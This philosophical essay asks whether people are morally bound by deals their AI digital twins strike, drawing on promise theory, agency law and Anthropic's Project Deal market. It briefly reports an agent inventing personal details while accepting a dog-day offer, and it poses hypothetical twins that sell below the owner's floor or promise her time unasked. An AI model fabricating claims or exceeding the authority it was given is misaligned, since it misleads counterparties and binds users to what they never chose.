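# Whether people are morally bound by promises and concessions their digital twin makes in negotiation

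## What does it mean for a digital twin to make a promise in your name?

A digital twin is an AI system fitted to one person's data and instructions so that it speaks and bargains as that person, its user, would. When a twin negotiates a sale, a rent or a salary with somebody else or their AI agent, it may reach an agreement that the user has never read. Whether the user then has a moral duty to carry it out is a question in the ethics of promising. Philosophers have written little about this exact question, but they have written a great deal about promises, and lawyers have written a great deal about people who act for others, so an answer has to start from that older work.

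Engineers use "digital twin" to mean a computational replica of a physical system, which they run for simulation and monitoring. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, adapt the term to "twin agents", which represent an absent colleague's knowledge and manner at work. They hold that such an agent should never impersonate the person or commit actions on the person's behalf, which rules out a twin that closes deals. But this is a design recommendation, and it doesn't settle what people owe each other if someone builds such a twin anyway.

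### Whose promise is it?

A principal is anyone in whose name someone or something else negotiates, such as a homeowner who sells through an estate agent. A user is the principal of a digital twin. The other side is the person who receives the twin's promise or concession, directly or through an AI agent of their own. A concession is a move towards the other side's position, such as $20 off the price or a later delivery date, made before the whole deal is closed.

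A promissory obligation is the moral duty to do something because one promised to do it. The promiser owes this duty to the person who received the promise. Someone who promises a bicycle to a buyer and then gives it to a needier stranger may have done some good, but the buyer in particular has a complaint.

With most of what AI systems write for people, it is clear who is promising. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on the promises that AI agents make to their own users, distinguishes those promises from text that an agent writes on the user's behalf, such as a drafted email, which it says carries no commitment of the agent's own. If the email commits anyone, the obvious candidate is the user, because she reads it and sends it. A digital twin that negotiates alone sends messages that she hasn't read. Its message to a buyer still has the form of her promise, but she does nothing at that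 moment that could make it one.

Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, sorts AI agents by how much the user delegates to them. At the lowest level, an agent fills a shopping basket or prepares a draft, and the user must explicitly approve it before anything goes through. One level up, it renews a subscription by itself within a spending cap. Higher still, it books, buys and sometimes signs for the user, under a permission that third parties can verify. At the top, it runs the whole process of comparing, booking and paying. When the user no longer approves each action, her only part in the deal is that she set the system up earlier and sent it out to negotiate. If that was an authorisation, meaning an act of giving another the power to commit her, it might bind her as reading and sending an email would, though whether it can is the main point in dispute.

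In Promise Theory, a formal way of modelling cooperation, a digital twin cannot make a promise in your name. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes as its key principle that no agent may promise anything on behalf of another. But "promise" has a very wide meaning in this theory. It covers the fit between a lock and its key, and an animal with eyes counts as promising to be able to see. The principle helps a modeller trace which part of a system caused what, but it isn't an argument about what a seller owes a buyer.

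### What a court would enforce and what the user owes

Lawyers ask a related question, which is when an agent can bind the principal to perform a contract (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2025). The answer depends partly on actual authority, meaning the power the principal gave the agent, in words or by implication, to make commitments on the principal's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) illustrates the limits of this authority with an agent who spends $150 when the principal allowed up to $100.

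The law holds principals to their agents' contracts largely for practical reasons. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that if principals could keep the profitable contracts and refuse to honour the others, third parties could never rely on an agent, and principals would have no reason to use one.

The moral question is what the user owes the other side, which can differ from what a court would enforce. Common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to give something for nothing, and hardly anyone sues over a few dollars, yet a person who breaks a small or generous promise may still wrong the one who counted on it. A legislature might also hold people to whatever their software agreed to so that trade can go on, but a user who wanted to refuse would not necessarily be breaking her word.

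The law is still relevant. Courts and legal scholars have long dealt with agents who overstep their authority, and some of their reasons, such as the unfairness of keeping only the good bargains, look like moral reasons too. But these reasons need a moral defence, which a statute or precedent doesn't supply.

### Project Deal

People have already carried out agreements of this kind. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small classified market that the AI company set up in December 2025 for staff in its San Francisco office. AI agents did all the bargaining, and the staff then exchanged the goods. The company gave each of the 69 employees it recruited a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adding the value of what they had sold and subtracting the value of what they had bought. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about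 what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. One wanted to come across as nice and not as a haggler, another wanted the agent to lowball, and a third, Rowan, asked for one that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

The answers went into each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. These agents were digital twins by the definition above, though limited ones, because each was based on only one short interview.

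The agents then posted listings on Slack and haggled in ordinary language. They didn't consult their users while bargaining, and no human approved the deals. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Afterwards the participants met and exchanged the goods.

Some of the deals were odd. One participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Mikaela had told her agent that it could buy one item for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which her colleague Shy brought in. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. The agent that accepted made up details about itself, including that it had been busy moving into a new place. The two people went through with the day anyway.

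Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run, Run A, was real. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

The model an agent ran on affected the price. One seller had a broken folding bicycle, about ten years old. When both agents were Opus, the seller's asked for around $75, the buyer's countered with $55, and they closed at $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, the price was $38. These prices come from parallel runs, so the buyer paid at most one of them. Across all items that sold at least twice, the average effect was smaller. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, and the median price was $12.

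People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. They rated the fairness of Opus agents' deals at 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. A user's satisfaction with a deal is therefore weak evidence that her twin bargained well.

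For the moral question, the four runs matter more than the prices. Participants didn't learn which run was real until they had completed a survey about all of them. The agents negotiated and closed deals in similar language in every run, but only the agreements of Run A led anyone to hand over a snowboard. It would be strange to say that the participants also owed each other goods under the three simulated runs. Anthropic draws no moral conclusion from this, but it seems to follow that a twin's words cannot by themselves amount to a promise by the user. If they ever amount to one, it is because of something the people involved did or understood beforehand.

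That also limits what the exchanges in Run A can show. The participants were volunteers, and Anthropic had told them in advance that the trades their agents agreed would be carried out. Anyone who joined on that understanding had arguably promised to go along with the result, so when she handed over her goods she may have been keeping her own promise and not the twin's. The participants were also colleagues who would keep seeing each other, and they were trading cheap things with $100 of their employer's money, so for most of them the embarrassment of refusing would have outweighed the savings. Anthropic's account doesn't mention anyone refusing. It also doesn't say that anyone asked the participants whether they felt obliged; the survey questions it describes are about fairness, satisfaction and which run they preferred. A footnote adds that the set-up does not reflect how the company thinks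 agents should be deployed in the real world.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had employees in six offices trade books through agents. Each agent worked from a five-minute chat with its user, which let it match the user's preference on 61% of pairs of books. The stakes may not stay this low. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report from October 2026, looks ahead to agents that bargain over salary offers and settle customer service disputes. The report's unnamed sources say Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers negotiate for their clients, and is considering how often an agent should consult its user and whether agents should carry digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report on the same story, compares such a document to a power of attorney.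 It could show a buyer what the twin has permission to agree to, which the buyer would otherwise have to judge mostly from the twin's messages.

### Dana, Omar and the bicycle

An invented example is simpler than an office market. Dana lets her twin sell her bicycle and privately sets a floor of $300, the lowest price it may accept. The bicycle is worth $350 to Omar, who has spent $40 on van hire that he can't get back. He knows he is bargaining with Dana's twin. Dana doesn't read any of the messages during the bargaining. The story then has four versions.

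- Case A: the twin agrees to sell at $320.
- Case B: the twin agrees to sell at $260. Omar could not know of the floor.
- Case C: the twin agrees to sell at $320 and adds a year of weekly cycling lessons, given by Dana.
- Case D: the twin offers $310 and tells Omar that it will hold that price until Friday. Dana finds out on Thursday, before Omar has answered.

"Agrees" and "offers" describe the text that the twin sends. They imply nothing about a mind behind it.

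In Case A the deal meets every condition Dana set, and the price is $20 above her floor. But she didn't know who the buyer was, what he would pay, or that there was a deal at all. The duplicate snowboard came about in much the same way, if its buyer's instructions allowed it, since he probably wouldn't have bought it himself. Because only Dana's knowledge is missing, Case A isolates the question of whether a person can be obliged to keep a promise whose content she never saw.

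In Case B, the twin also breaks an instruction by agreeing to $260, which is $40 below Dana's floor. Neither Dana nor Omar was obviously careless, since she set the limit and he had no way to discover it. Omar also has more at stake than in Case A. The bicycle is worth $350 to him, so he gains $90 by buying it at $260, compared with $30 at $320.

In Case C the twin breaks no explicit instruction, since Dana set a minimum price and said nothing about lessons. The case stands apart because the twin promised around fifty sessions of her own time, which she can't buy or easily pass to someone else. Omar's position is also different, because he can see the surprising term and might wonder whether Dana meant it. Andersson and Elmqvist explain why that is hard to work out from outside. When a twin's message looks wrong, the reader can't tell whether the system has a poor picture of the person, the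 reader doesn't know the person's view, or the model has malfunctioned. They reached this by thinking through a system still under construction, not by testing one, but it fits Omar's situation well. He could ask Dana directly, though whether he ought to is a separate question.

In Case D, Omar has accepted nothing, so there is no sale yet. The price is within Dana's limit, so the twin has broken no instruction. Dana also learns of the twin's message in time to write to Omar before he replies, which she can't do in the other three cases. On Thursday, Omar has only a concession on price and an assurance that it will stand for one more day.

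## Why do promises bind, and must the promiser know what was promised?

In Case A, Dana's twin agrees to sell her bicycle to Omar for $320, and Dana finds out afterwards. Refusing to hand it over would break her word only if she had given it. Philosophers disagree about what giving one's word requires because they disagree about why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts their theories into four families. The obligation may come from people's power to bind themselves, the expectations a promise creates, a social convention, or a commitment two people make jointly. The conclusions about Dana are inferences from these theories.

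The theories are easiest to compare if Dana has done as little as possible. Suppose she set up the twin and switched it on, but hasn't read its message to Omar and never told him or any other buyer that she would stand by what it agreed to. The message is then a bare unseen promise.

### A power to bind oneself

A normative power is the ability to create or cancel a duty by an act intended to do so. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, gives the familiar example of consent. Someone can make it permissible for a worker to enter her apartment just by telling him he may. On the normative power theory, promising works similarly, except that the speaker gives herself a duty. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined promising along these lines in 1977, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*. On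 his definition, the promiser communicates an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication, and to give the other person a right to performance.

David Hume, writing in the eighteenth century, found it mysterious that people could bind themselves just by saying so, and compared it to a priest turning bread into flesh with a form of words. Philosophers who think we have this power usually reply by explaining why it is worth having. Raz thinks it gives people more control over their lives, since they can commit themselves to others and so work with them. David Owens thinks people often want authority over what somebody else does, and want it for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, which is worth something to me beyond knowing that you probably will.

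Shiffrin's explanation starts from close relationships. She describes two friends considering a joint step, such as moving to the same city. One badly wants to move, but only if the other comes too. The other is inclined to go but has attractive alternatives. If neither could promise, the keener friend could only hope, offer inducements or keep arguing, any of which might sour the friendship. A promise ends the discussion. The less keen friend transfers his right to decide on the merits to the other, who can then insist on the move or release him from it.

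On all three versions, the promiser has to do something with the intention of binding herself, and Dana hasn't done so in the case of a bare unseen promise. She didn't have the intention towards Omar that "I'll sell it to you for $320" expresses, and she shared what she did intend only with her twin. Raz's reason for valuing the power also counts against binding her, since a duty she acquired without communicating anything to anyone would reduce her control over her life. Omar might well want authority over what happens to the bicycle, as Owens would expect, but that doesn't show that Dana gave it to him.

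A defender of twins could also use Raz's reasoning. If promises bind because it is desirable that people can make them, then perhaps people can also bind themselves just by switching on a twin, since it would be convenient to sell things while they sleep. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, attacks that kind of inference. A legislature can create a legal power because it would be useful, but the power exists because the legislature acted. Murphy argues that outside the law and other social rules, usefulness alone can't show that anybody has the power, and he thinks Raz never defended the step. His target is the idea of a natural power to promise in general, which many philosophers still accept, but his objection is harder to resist when the supposed power is new. The convenience of trading through twins looks like a reason to adopt a rule about them,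 but it doesn't show that Dana already owes Omar a bicycle.

### Scanlon's Principle F

T. M. Scanlon derives the duty to keep promises from a more general duty not to manipulate other people unfairly. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, sets six conditions, including that the promiser deliberately assures someone that she will do a thing and knows that the other person wants the assurance. If all six hold, she must do it unless she has a special justification or the other person releases her. Warning the other person that she has changed her mind isn't enough, although it can be under some of Scanlon's other principles, as the Pomona College lecture notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain.

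Here are the clauses for Case A, taking the sale to Omar at $320 as the thing promised.

1. Dana voluntarily and intentionally leads Omar to expect the sale. He does expect it, but she hasn't intentionally led him to, since she has never heard of him or the price.
2. Dana knows that Omar wants to be assured of the sale. She doesn't.
3. Dana acts in order to give him that assurance, and has good reason to think she has succeeded. She had no such aim about this sale, and doesn't know that anybody has agreed to anything.
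4. Omar knows that Dana has these intentions and beliefs. He may think so, but he can't know it, because she doesn't have them.
5. Dana intends Omar to know about them, and knows that he does. She has no thoughts about what Omar knows.
6. Omar knows that Dana has the knowledge and intention in clause 5. Again, there is nothing there for him to know.

All six clauses fail. As it stands, Scanlon's clause 2 requires the promiser to know that the other person wants assurance about the particular act, so goodwill towards buyers in general wouldn't satisfy it. Roth, in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, draws attention to this requirement and argues that any theory needs some condition to rule out promises nobody welcomes.

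Strictly, Principle F only states when someone is obliged, so a person might still be obliged when a clause fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* nevertheless reads clause 2, on its face, as a requirement, and objects that everyday morality doesn't have one like it. That objection seems right. If I promise to water your plants without knowing whether you care, I should still water them. So Dana's ignorance of what Omar wants may not matter much. The first and third clauses are harder to drop, because a person who never meant to assure anyone of anything doesn't seem to have promised.

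Dana might be able to satisfy Principle F with a general aim. When she switches the twin on, she might intend that whoever bargains with it should be able to count on the result. She would then be promising a sale to whoever reaches a deal with the twin, at whatever price they agree, rather than a sale to Omar at $320. She can know that buyers want this assurance, since there would be little point in haggling with a twin whose deals meant nothing, and she can act with the aim of giving it to them.

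But if she keeps this aim to herself, the later clauses still fail, because Omar has to know what she intends and his only evidence is text from the twin. Suppose instead that Dana writes in the listing that her twin is handling the sale and that she'll sell at any price it agrees to. Omar reads this before he starts bargaining, so he knows what she intends. Dana can know that anyone who came through the listing knows it too, even though she couldn't name him. All six clauses then seem to hold for the general promise, which Dana made herself, and she learns from the twin's $320 price what keeping it involves.

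There are also doubts about whether promises bind because of the expectations they create. In Scanlon's example of the Profligate Pal, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, but he has broken so many promises that the lender doesn't believe him. On Scanlon's account, the promise creates no obligation, and any duty the man has to repay comes from something else, such as gratitude. Shiffrin finds this unconvincing. The lender might say that the money isn't a gift and that he regards the man as bound, however unlikely repayment is. She also thinks it would be harsh if people with bad records could no longer make binding promises, since they would have no way to show that they had changed.

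If Shiffrin is right, a promise can bind even if nobody expects it to be kept. Omar's expectation would then be unnecessary for Dana's obligation and presumably not enough to create it, so his sincere belief that he had bought a bicycle would not be a good reason to hold her to the sale. His belief may give her other duties, such as warning him quickly, but it doesn't make the twin's promise hers.

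Another old objection to expectation theories is that they are circular. You normally expect me to keep a promise because you think I'm obliged to. If I'm obliged only because you expect it, your expectation had no basis. The problem is worse with a twin. A buyer who meets Dana might trust her because she seems honest or plainly wants to sell. Omar has only the twin's messages, so he mostly has to reason that Dana will go through with the sale because the twin's agreement binds her, which is what he would need to establish.

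### A convention that could change

Hume thought promises were impossible without a social convention, even among people who could read each other's minds. He argued that people learn that everyone does better when agreements are kept, and come to feel that breaking one is morally wrong. John Rawls distinguished two kinds of rules. Some give advice about an activity that could go on without them, such as tips for good writing. Others create the activity, as the rules of baseball do, since nobody could hit a home run if the game didn't exist. Rawls puts promising in the second group. Under its central rule, a person who voluntarily and deliberately says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless she has an accepted excuse.

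The rule of a game doesn't by itself create a moral duty. Rawls derives the duty to keep promises from fairness, which requires a person to do her part in an institution if it is just and she has willingly taken its benefits or used its opportunities. Someone who relies on other people's promises but breaks her own is a free rider.

Dana hasn't said "I promise", or anything else, to Omar. But a convention theory leaves more room for bare unseen promises than the theories above, because people can change the rules. A society could come to treat what a person's twin writes as that person's own words. If that practice were just, and Dana sent out a twin in order to profit from the practice, fairness would oblige her to accept the result. Such a rule probably doesn't exist yet, since so few people have bargained through a twin. Rawls thinks that one can judge whether the practice of promising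 is just only after spelling out its circumstances and excuses, and a rule that held people to every sentence their software produced, even when it malfunctioned, might well be unjust.

Convention theories also have trouble explaining why Dana would owe anything to Omar in particular. On a simple convention theory, a person who breaks a promise lets down everyone who depends on the practice. Scanlon objected that she mainly wrongs the person she promised. Murphy, who sides with Hume, accepts that his view must deny this part of common sense. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace combine the two approaches. On their view, the convention gives Omar a reason to trust the promise, and breaking it wrongs him because it betrays that trust. This also avoids the circle, but it requires a convention for Omar to rely on, so it would help him only once people had settled what a twin's promise counts for.

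### Commitments that two people make together

Margaret Gilbert argues that a promise is a joint commitment, in which two people together commit themselves to a plan for one of them to do something. To create it, each must openly express to the other that they are ready to be committed in this way, and both expressions must be common knowledge between them. Roughly, this means each knows what the other has expressed and knows that the other knows it.

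This rules out a bare unseen promise, since Dana hasn't expressed any readiness to Omar. If Omar had also left the bargaining to an AI agent, neither would have expressed anything to the other. The two Project Deal employees whose agents arranged a day with a dog were in that position, so any joint commitment between them must have come from their joining the market.

Gilbert's condition requires people to be open with each other, but the plan they commit to can be general. Two people can openly commit themselves to going on holiday wherever the cheapest flight goes, before they know where that is. So her account, like Scanlon's, doesn't settle whether Dana could have committed herself in advance to a deal she hadn't seen.

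### Promising without knowing what

People fairly often make promises that leave some details open. A woman tells a friend that on his birthday she'll do whatever he asks, and he asks her to help carry a piano up three flights of stairs. Not having known about the piano would be a poor excuse for refusing. A man who has to leave before the plumber finishes gives her a signed blank cheque and tells her to fill in the amount of the bill. Two neighbours who can't agree about a fence promise to accept a third neighbour's ruling. If the third neighbour decides that one of them should pay $400, he can't refuse on the grounds that he never agreed to that amount.

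These people know how the content of their promise will be settled, and roughly what its limits are. The friend will name something, the plumber will write down what she is owed, and the arbitrator will hear both sides and decide. If the arbitrator took a bribe, the loser can reasonably refuse to comply, because that isn't the procedure he accepted. If a stranger finds the blank cheque in the street and fills it in, the man who signed it has promised the stranger nothing, even if the bank pays.

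The limits are often unspoken. The neighbours asked about a fence, so the arbitrator can't award one of them the other's car. The plumber can't write in ten times her bill. The birthday promise is the vaguest, but the friend would be taking advantage if he asked for her savings, and she wouldn't be bound to rob a shop if he asked her to. Liberto (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, notes that a promise may fail because of its content, and on Shiffrin's view nobody can promise to do something immoral. If someone offered to do anything that anyone ever asked, it would be hard to see this as a serious promise.

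A promise is useful largely because it binds whether or not the promised act still looks like a good idea. This helps explain why not knowing the content does so little to weaken a promise. Raz described the reasons that promises create as independent of content, meaning that the promiser has a reason to do the thing because she promised, not because of what the thing is. Shiffrin describes someone who wants to end an argument with a fan, so she promises to listen to a singer's new album even though she is confident she'll hate it. She doesn't have to see any merit in listening. If a promiser can give up the right to decide on the merits after weighing them, it's not clear why she can't do so before she knows what they are, as long as she understands roughly what she might be giving up.

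That last condition is important. Hart, in a passage that Murphy quotes, limits binding promises to "sane persons understanding their position". The neighbours understand their position even though they don't know what the arbitrator will rule. Dana understands hers if she knows that the twin can close a sale in free conversation, that nobody will check the deal first, and that the twin may accept less than she would have. If she thinks it only collects offers for her to review, she doesn't understand her position, and it would be unfair to treat her as if she had accepted an arbitrator.

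An arbitrator should be neutral, whereas a twin bargains on Dana's side, which ought to make it easier for her to accept the outcome in advance. However, most people can better predict how a neighbour might rule on a fence than what a language model might agree to. The people who joined Project Deal knew the procedure, and their budgets limited what their agents could spend, but not what the agents might offer in free time or favours.

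### Whose promise was it?

One could object that a promise has to be the promiser's own communicated act. The sentence about $320 came from the twin, and no general promise can make Dana its sender. Raz's definition seems to support this objection, and so does *Normative powers without conventions*, which defends the view that people exercise a normative power by communicating a suitable intention.

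The objection succeeds against the bare unseen promise, but not against the listing in which Dana undertook to sell at any price the twin agreed, because the listing was her own communicated act. According to *Normative powers without conventions*, the content of the intention that someone communicates helps to fix what she must do. Dana communicated an intention to honour the twin's price, so she must honour it. The $320 is like the reading on an electricity meter when a tenant has promised to pay for what she uses. The reading settles how much she owes, although the meter has made no promise. Dana's obligation can therefore extend no further than her general promise did. If she promised only to honour a price, this argument doesn't commit her to anything else the twin agreed.

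It also follows that Dana has to communicate the general promise to Omar. She could put it in the listing or instruct the twin to pass it on, and the relayed message would be hers just as a letter would be. But if the twin produces the sentence "Dana will honour anything I agree" without her having told it to, Omar has only received another bare unseen promise, which can't support the first.

Dana doesn't know who Omar is when she writes the listing, but that seems to be a smaller difficulty. Someone who puts up a poster offering a reward for a lost cat is committed to giving it to whoever brings the cat back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases from Liberto in which the promisee is absent or not yet specified when the obligation begins, and Liberto concludes that acceptance can come later. Omar can accept by bargaining and closing the deal.

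Even if Dana wrote nothing, Omar might take the presence of a selling twin as a sign that she would go through with its sales. Shiffrin points out that even philosophers who reject convention theories agree that custom settles which words, gestures or silences count as making a commitment. Raising a hand at an auction is a bid because everyone there treats it as one. Switching on a selling twin could likewise come to count as a general promise to honor its sales, and Dana would then make that promise by switching hers on, provided she knew what it meant. The promise would no longer be bare, because her own act would have communicated it. Until there is such a custom, Omar can only make a good guess at her intentions.

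Everything here depends on Dana promising in advance to honour the result. She could also become bound by authorising someone else to make promises for her, but the table does not cover that or any general promise to the other side.

| Theory | What the promiser must do | Does a bare unseen promise bind the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative power | Communicate an intention to take on the obligation | No, because she has communicated no such intention to the other side |
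| Expectation (Principle F) | Knowingly and deliberately give the other side assurance, with both aware of it | Not under Principle F, though the other side's expectation may give her lesser duties |
| Convention | Voluntarily and deliberately do what a just practice counts as promising | Probably not now, though it could if a just practice came to treat a twin's words as hers |
| Joint commitment | Openly express readiness to be committed, as the other side also does | No, because she has expressed no readiness to the other side |

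## Can one person make a promise for another?

Nobody can put you under an obligation just by announcing that you'll do something. If a stranger tells Omar that Dana will sell him her bicycle, Dana owes Omar nothing. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*, counts promises about other people's actions as void, but he also holds that people can promise and bargain through others. The usual way to reconcile these claims is to say that someone can make a promise for you if you have authorised them to, and Dana never authorised the stranger.

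Suppose Dana has no digital twin. She asks her friend Priya to sell the bicycle for at least $300, then goes hiking for the weekend without phone signal. Priya haggles with Omar and they agree on $320. This is Case A with a human agent, and most people would probably say that Dana now owes Omar the bicycle, although she has never heard of him. It is harder to say why, and the reason matters because a twin might be able to do only some of what Priya did.

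### Hobbes on actors and authors

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), compares representing someone to acting on a stage. The Latin *persona* meant a disguise or mask, and Hobbes calls anyone who represents another person an actor. If the person he represents owns his words, she is their author. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor has it when he holds a commission from the person whose right it is. A covenant (a binding agreement) that he makes with this authority binds the author as fully as one she made herself.

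So Priya is the actor and Dana is the author. Dana can own words she hasn't heard, so it doesn't matter that she was on a hillside at the time.

Hobbes also holds that an author is bound only within the authority she gave the actor. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at their own risk, though they can ask for proof of it. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the covenant binds him alone. Children and people who have lost their reason can't be authors. A guardian may act for them, but they own what he did only if they later gain or regain their reason and judge it reasonable. An author therefore seems to need the ability to understand what she is authorising.

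The comparison with ownership leaves out a distinction that Hobbes needs. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) distinguishes permission to do something from the power to do it for somebody else. If Dana lets Priya use her kitchen, Priya has a right to cook there, but that doesn't make Dana the author of what Priya cooks. Permission only removes an objection to what Priya does. To bind Dana, Priya needs to be able to change what Dana owes.

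Hobbes may also make people into authors too easily. He argues that subjects author everything their sovereign does, including things they would have opposed, and few people now accept that. So if we say that Dana owns Priya's words, we need to say what Dana did to make them hers. She might have sent Priya as a messenger, given Priya a power of her own, or promised in advance to honour whatever Priya agreed.

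### Priya as a messenger

In *The Apriori Foundations of the Civil Law* (1913, English translation 1983), the German philosopher Adolf Reinach distinguishes representatives from messengers. His distinction concerns what he calls social acts, such as promising, requesting and informing, which a person performs by addressing somebody else. On his account, a representative performs such an act in another person's name, while a messenger only conveys to the addressee an act that the sender has already performed.

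Reinach denies that the amount of freedom someone has determines whether he is a messenger or a representative. If you give someone a letter and let him decide whether to deliver it, he is still a messenger, even though the whole transaction depends on his decision. A representative may have the power to do just one thing in your name, such as cancel one particular promise.

If Priya were a messenger, Dana could owe Omar the bicycle through an offer Priya delivered. Before leaving, Dana writes three offers on cards, for $350, $335 and $320, and asks Priya to read out the next one each time a buyer refuses. Omar turns down the first two and accepts the third. Dana wrote the offer and Omar accepted it, so she has promised him the bicycle, just as if she had sent the offer by post. She chose the words on every card, even though she doesn't know which one he accepted.

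Priya didn't have any cards, however. She and Omar arrived at $320 by haggling, which is more than carrying messages, and nobody had offered that price before. The messenger model could still apply if Dana had sent a vaguer message, such as "I'll sell at whatever price you and Priya settle on". But then Priya would have delivered Dana's promise to honour the result, and the $320 would only fill in the amount.

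### Priya with a power of her own

Rachel Leow's account of agency in law, in *Understanding Agency* (2019), fits haggling better. She defines an agent as someone with a "proxy power", the power to exercise at least one of the principal's own powers. Dana has the power to sell her bicycle, and when she authorises Priya, Priya can use that same power. Leow gives three possible grounds for a proxy power, of which only the first applies to Dana: the principal may have expressed her will that the agent should have it, the agent may need it to protect the principal's interests, or the principal may be an artificial person, such as a company, which can only express its will through an agent.

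An agent can have authority without agreeing to it. Leow's *Clarifying mutual consent's role in agency law* argues against the common view that a principal and agent must both consent before the agent has actual authority. If Dana leaves a note saying that Priya may sell the bicycle, Priya can do so without having accepted the job. Reinach reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that accepting a commission gives an agent a duty to the principal but having a power doesn't. Priya could therefore also choose not to sell the bicycle.

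Reinach thinks that every person can take on obligations by her own acts, but can create them for someone else only if that person grants her the power to do so. Garcia-Godinez describes authorisation as a transfer of the principal's capacity to act. Reinach's "granting" seems more accurate, since Dana keeps her own power and could still sell the bicycle to another hiker.

In Case A, the power model works like this.

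1. The bicycle is Dana's, so she can promise to sell it.
2. Dana tells Priya that she may sell it in her name for $300 or more, which gives Priya a power to promise the bicycle on those terms.
3. Priya tells Omar, in Dana's name, that he can have it for $320.
4. Omar accepts, and Dana owes him the bicycle. Priya doesn't owe it to him, because she promised nothing in her own name.

If the bicycle belonged to Dana's sister, the argument would fail at the first step, because people can't authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. Garcia-Godinez applies this to crimes as well, so someone who orders a killing hasn't authorised it, even if the people involved call it authorisation.

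Omar could also be absent. Reinach argues that people can empower others to receive promises for them. If Omar's brother haggles on his behalf, and Priya promises the brother that Omar will get the bicycle, then Dana owes it to Omar as soon as his brother hears the promise. Two people can thus have obligations to each other when neither knows that the other exists. Reinach finds it remarkable that somebody can acquire an obligation without suspecting it, and explains this by distinguishing direct from indirect willing. Dana directly wants Priya to be able to sell the bicycle. She wants the sale to Omar only indirectly, as one possible result.

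### Does anyone really have such a power?

On the normative power theory, a bare unseen promise doesn't bind Dana, because she has communicated nothing to Omar. Here too she has communicated nothing to him, since she spoke only to Priya. The power model treats what Priya then said as Dana's own communication, but a sceptic could reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Reinach answers that anyone who thinks carefully about what representation is will see that it works this way. He regarded such truths as independent of any actual legal system, much like those of arithmetic. This answer won't persuade someone who has thought about it and doesn't see it. Reinach also distinguishes the obligations that arise from social acts from moral duties, so any conclusion about what Dana morally owes is an inference from his account. Leow's definition is about the law, so it can't settle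 the moral question by itself. Murphy's objection to natural powers also applies to a power to promise through friends, however convenient that power would be.

A better argument comes from what people already do. A man accepts a dinner invitation for his wife because she told him to say yes if it was on Saturday. A collector who can't get to an auction asks a friend to bid for her. If the wife or the collector later said "but I never agreed to anything", most people would find the excuse ridiculous without needing to know the law. Garcia-Godinez likewise argues that authorisation can work in informal settings, as long as people share norms about who can authorise whom to do what. Such norms plainly exist for human agents, and they are very old. A convention theorist can therefore accept the power model for Priya even if nobody has a natural power to appoint agents.

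Reinach separates having this power from being good at guessing what someone wants. Suppose a neighbour who knows Dana very well sells her bicycle without being asked, at exactly the price she would have chosen. He still hasn't bound her to anything. Priya, who has the power, can bind Dana even if she completely misjudges Dana's taste in buyers.

### A promise to honour what Priya agrees

Dana could also be bound by a promise of her own. Suppose that before she leaves, she messages Omar that she'll sell him the bicycle at any price he and Priya agree on. He accepts, haggles with Priya, and they settle on $320. Dana's message then obliges her to sell at that price, even if Priya has no power to make promises. A listing in which Dana promised to honour her twin's price would bind her in the same way.

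It matters whom Dana makes this promise to. Suppose she says nothing to Omar, the buyer, but tells Priya "I'll stand by whatever you agree". Reinach points out that a promise to the representative creates an obligation to the representative. If Dana then refuses to sell, she breaks her word to Priya. She lets Omar down too, but she didn't make this promise to him. She breaks a promise to Omar only if she promised him something herself or Priya had the power to promise it for her.

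In everyday life people rarely need to tell these models apart, because one sentence can support more than one of them. When Dana tells Omar, "Priya is selling it for me, so talk to her", Omar gets evidence that Priya has a power, and he may also hear a promise from Dana to honour the result. The difference matters when either the power or the promise is missing. If Omar never heard from Dana, the case for an obligation to him depends on Priya's power. It depends instead on what Dana told him if the agent can't hold a power or make a promise.

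### How much authority did Dana give?

An agent's actual authority can be express or implied. It is express when the principal puts it into words, as Dana did when she told Priya to sell the bicycle for at least $300. It is implied when it follows from what the principal says or does, or from what the job normally involves. Dana didn't say when the buyer could collect the bicycle or whether he could try it first, but Priya can hardly sell it without settling such things. If Priya promises Omar that he can collect it on Monday evening, Dana should have it ready.

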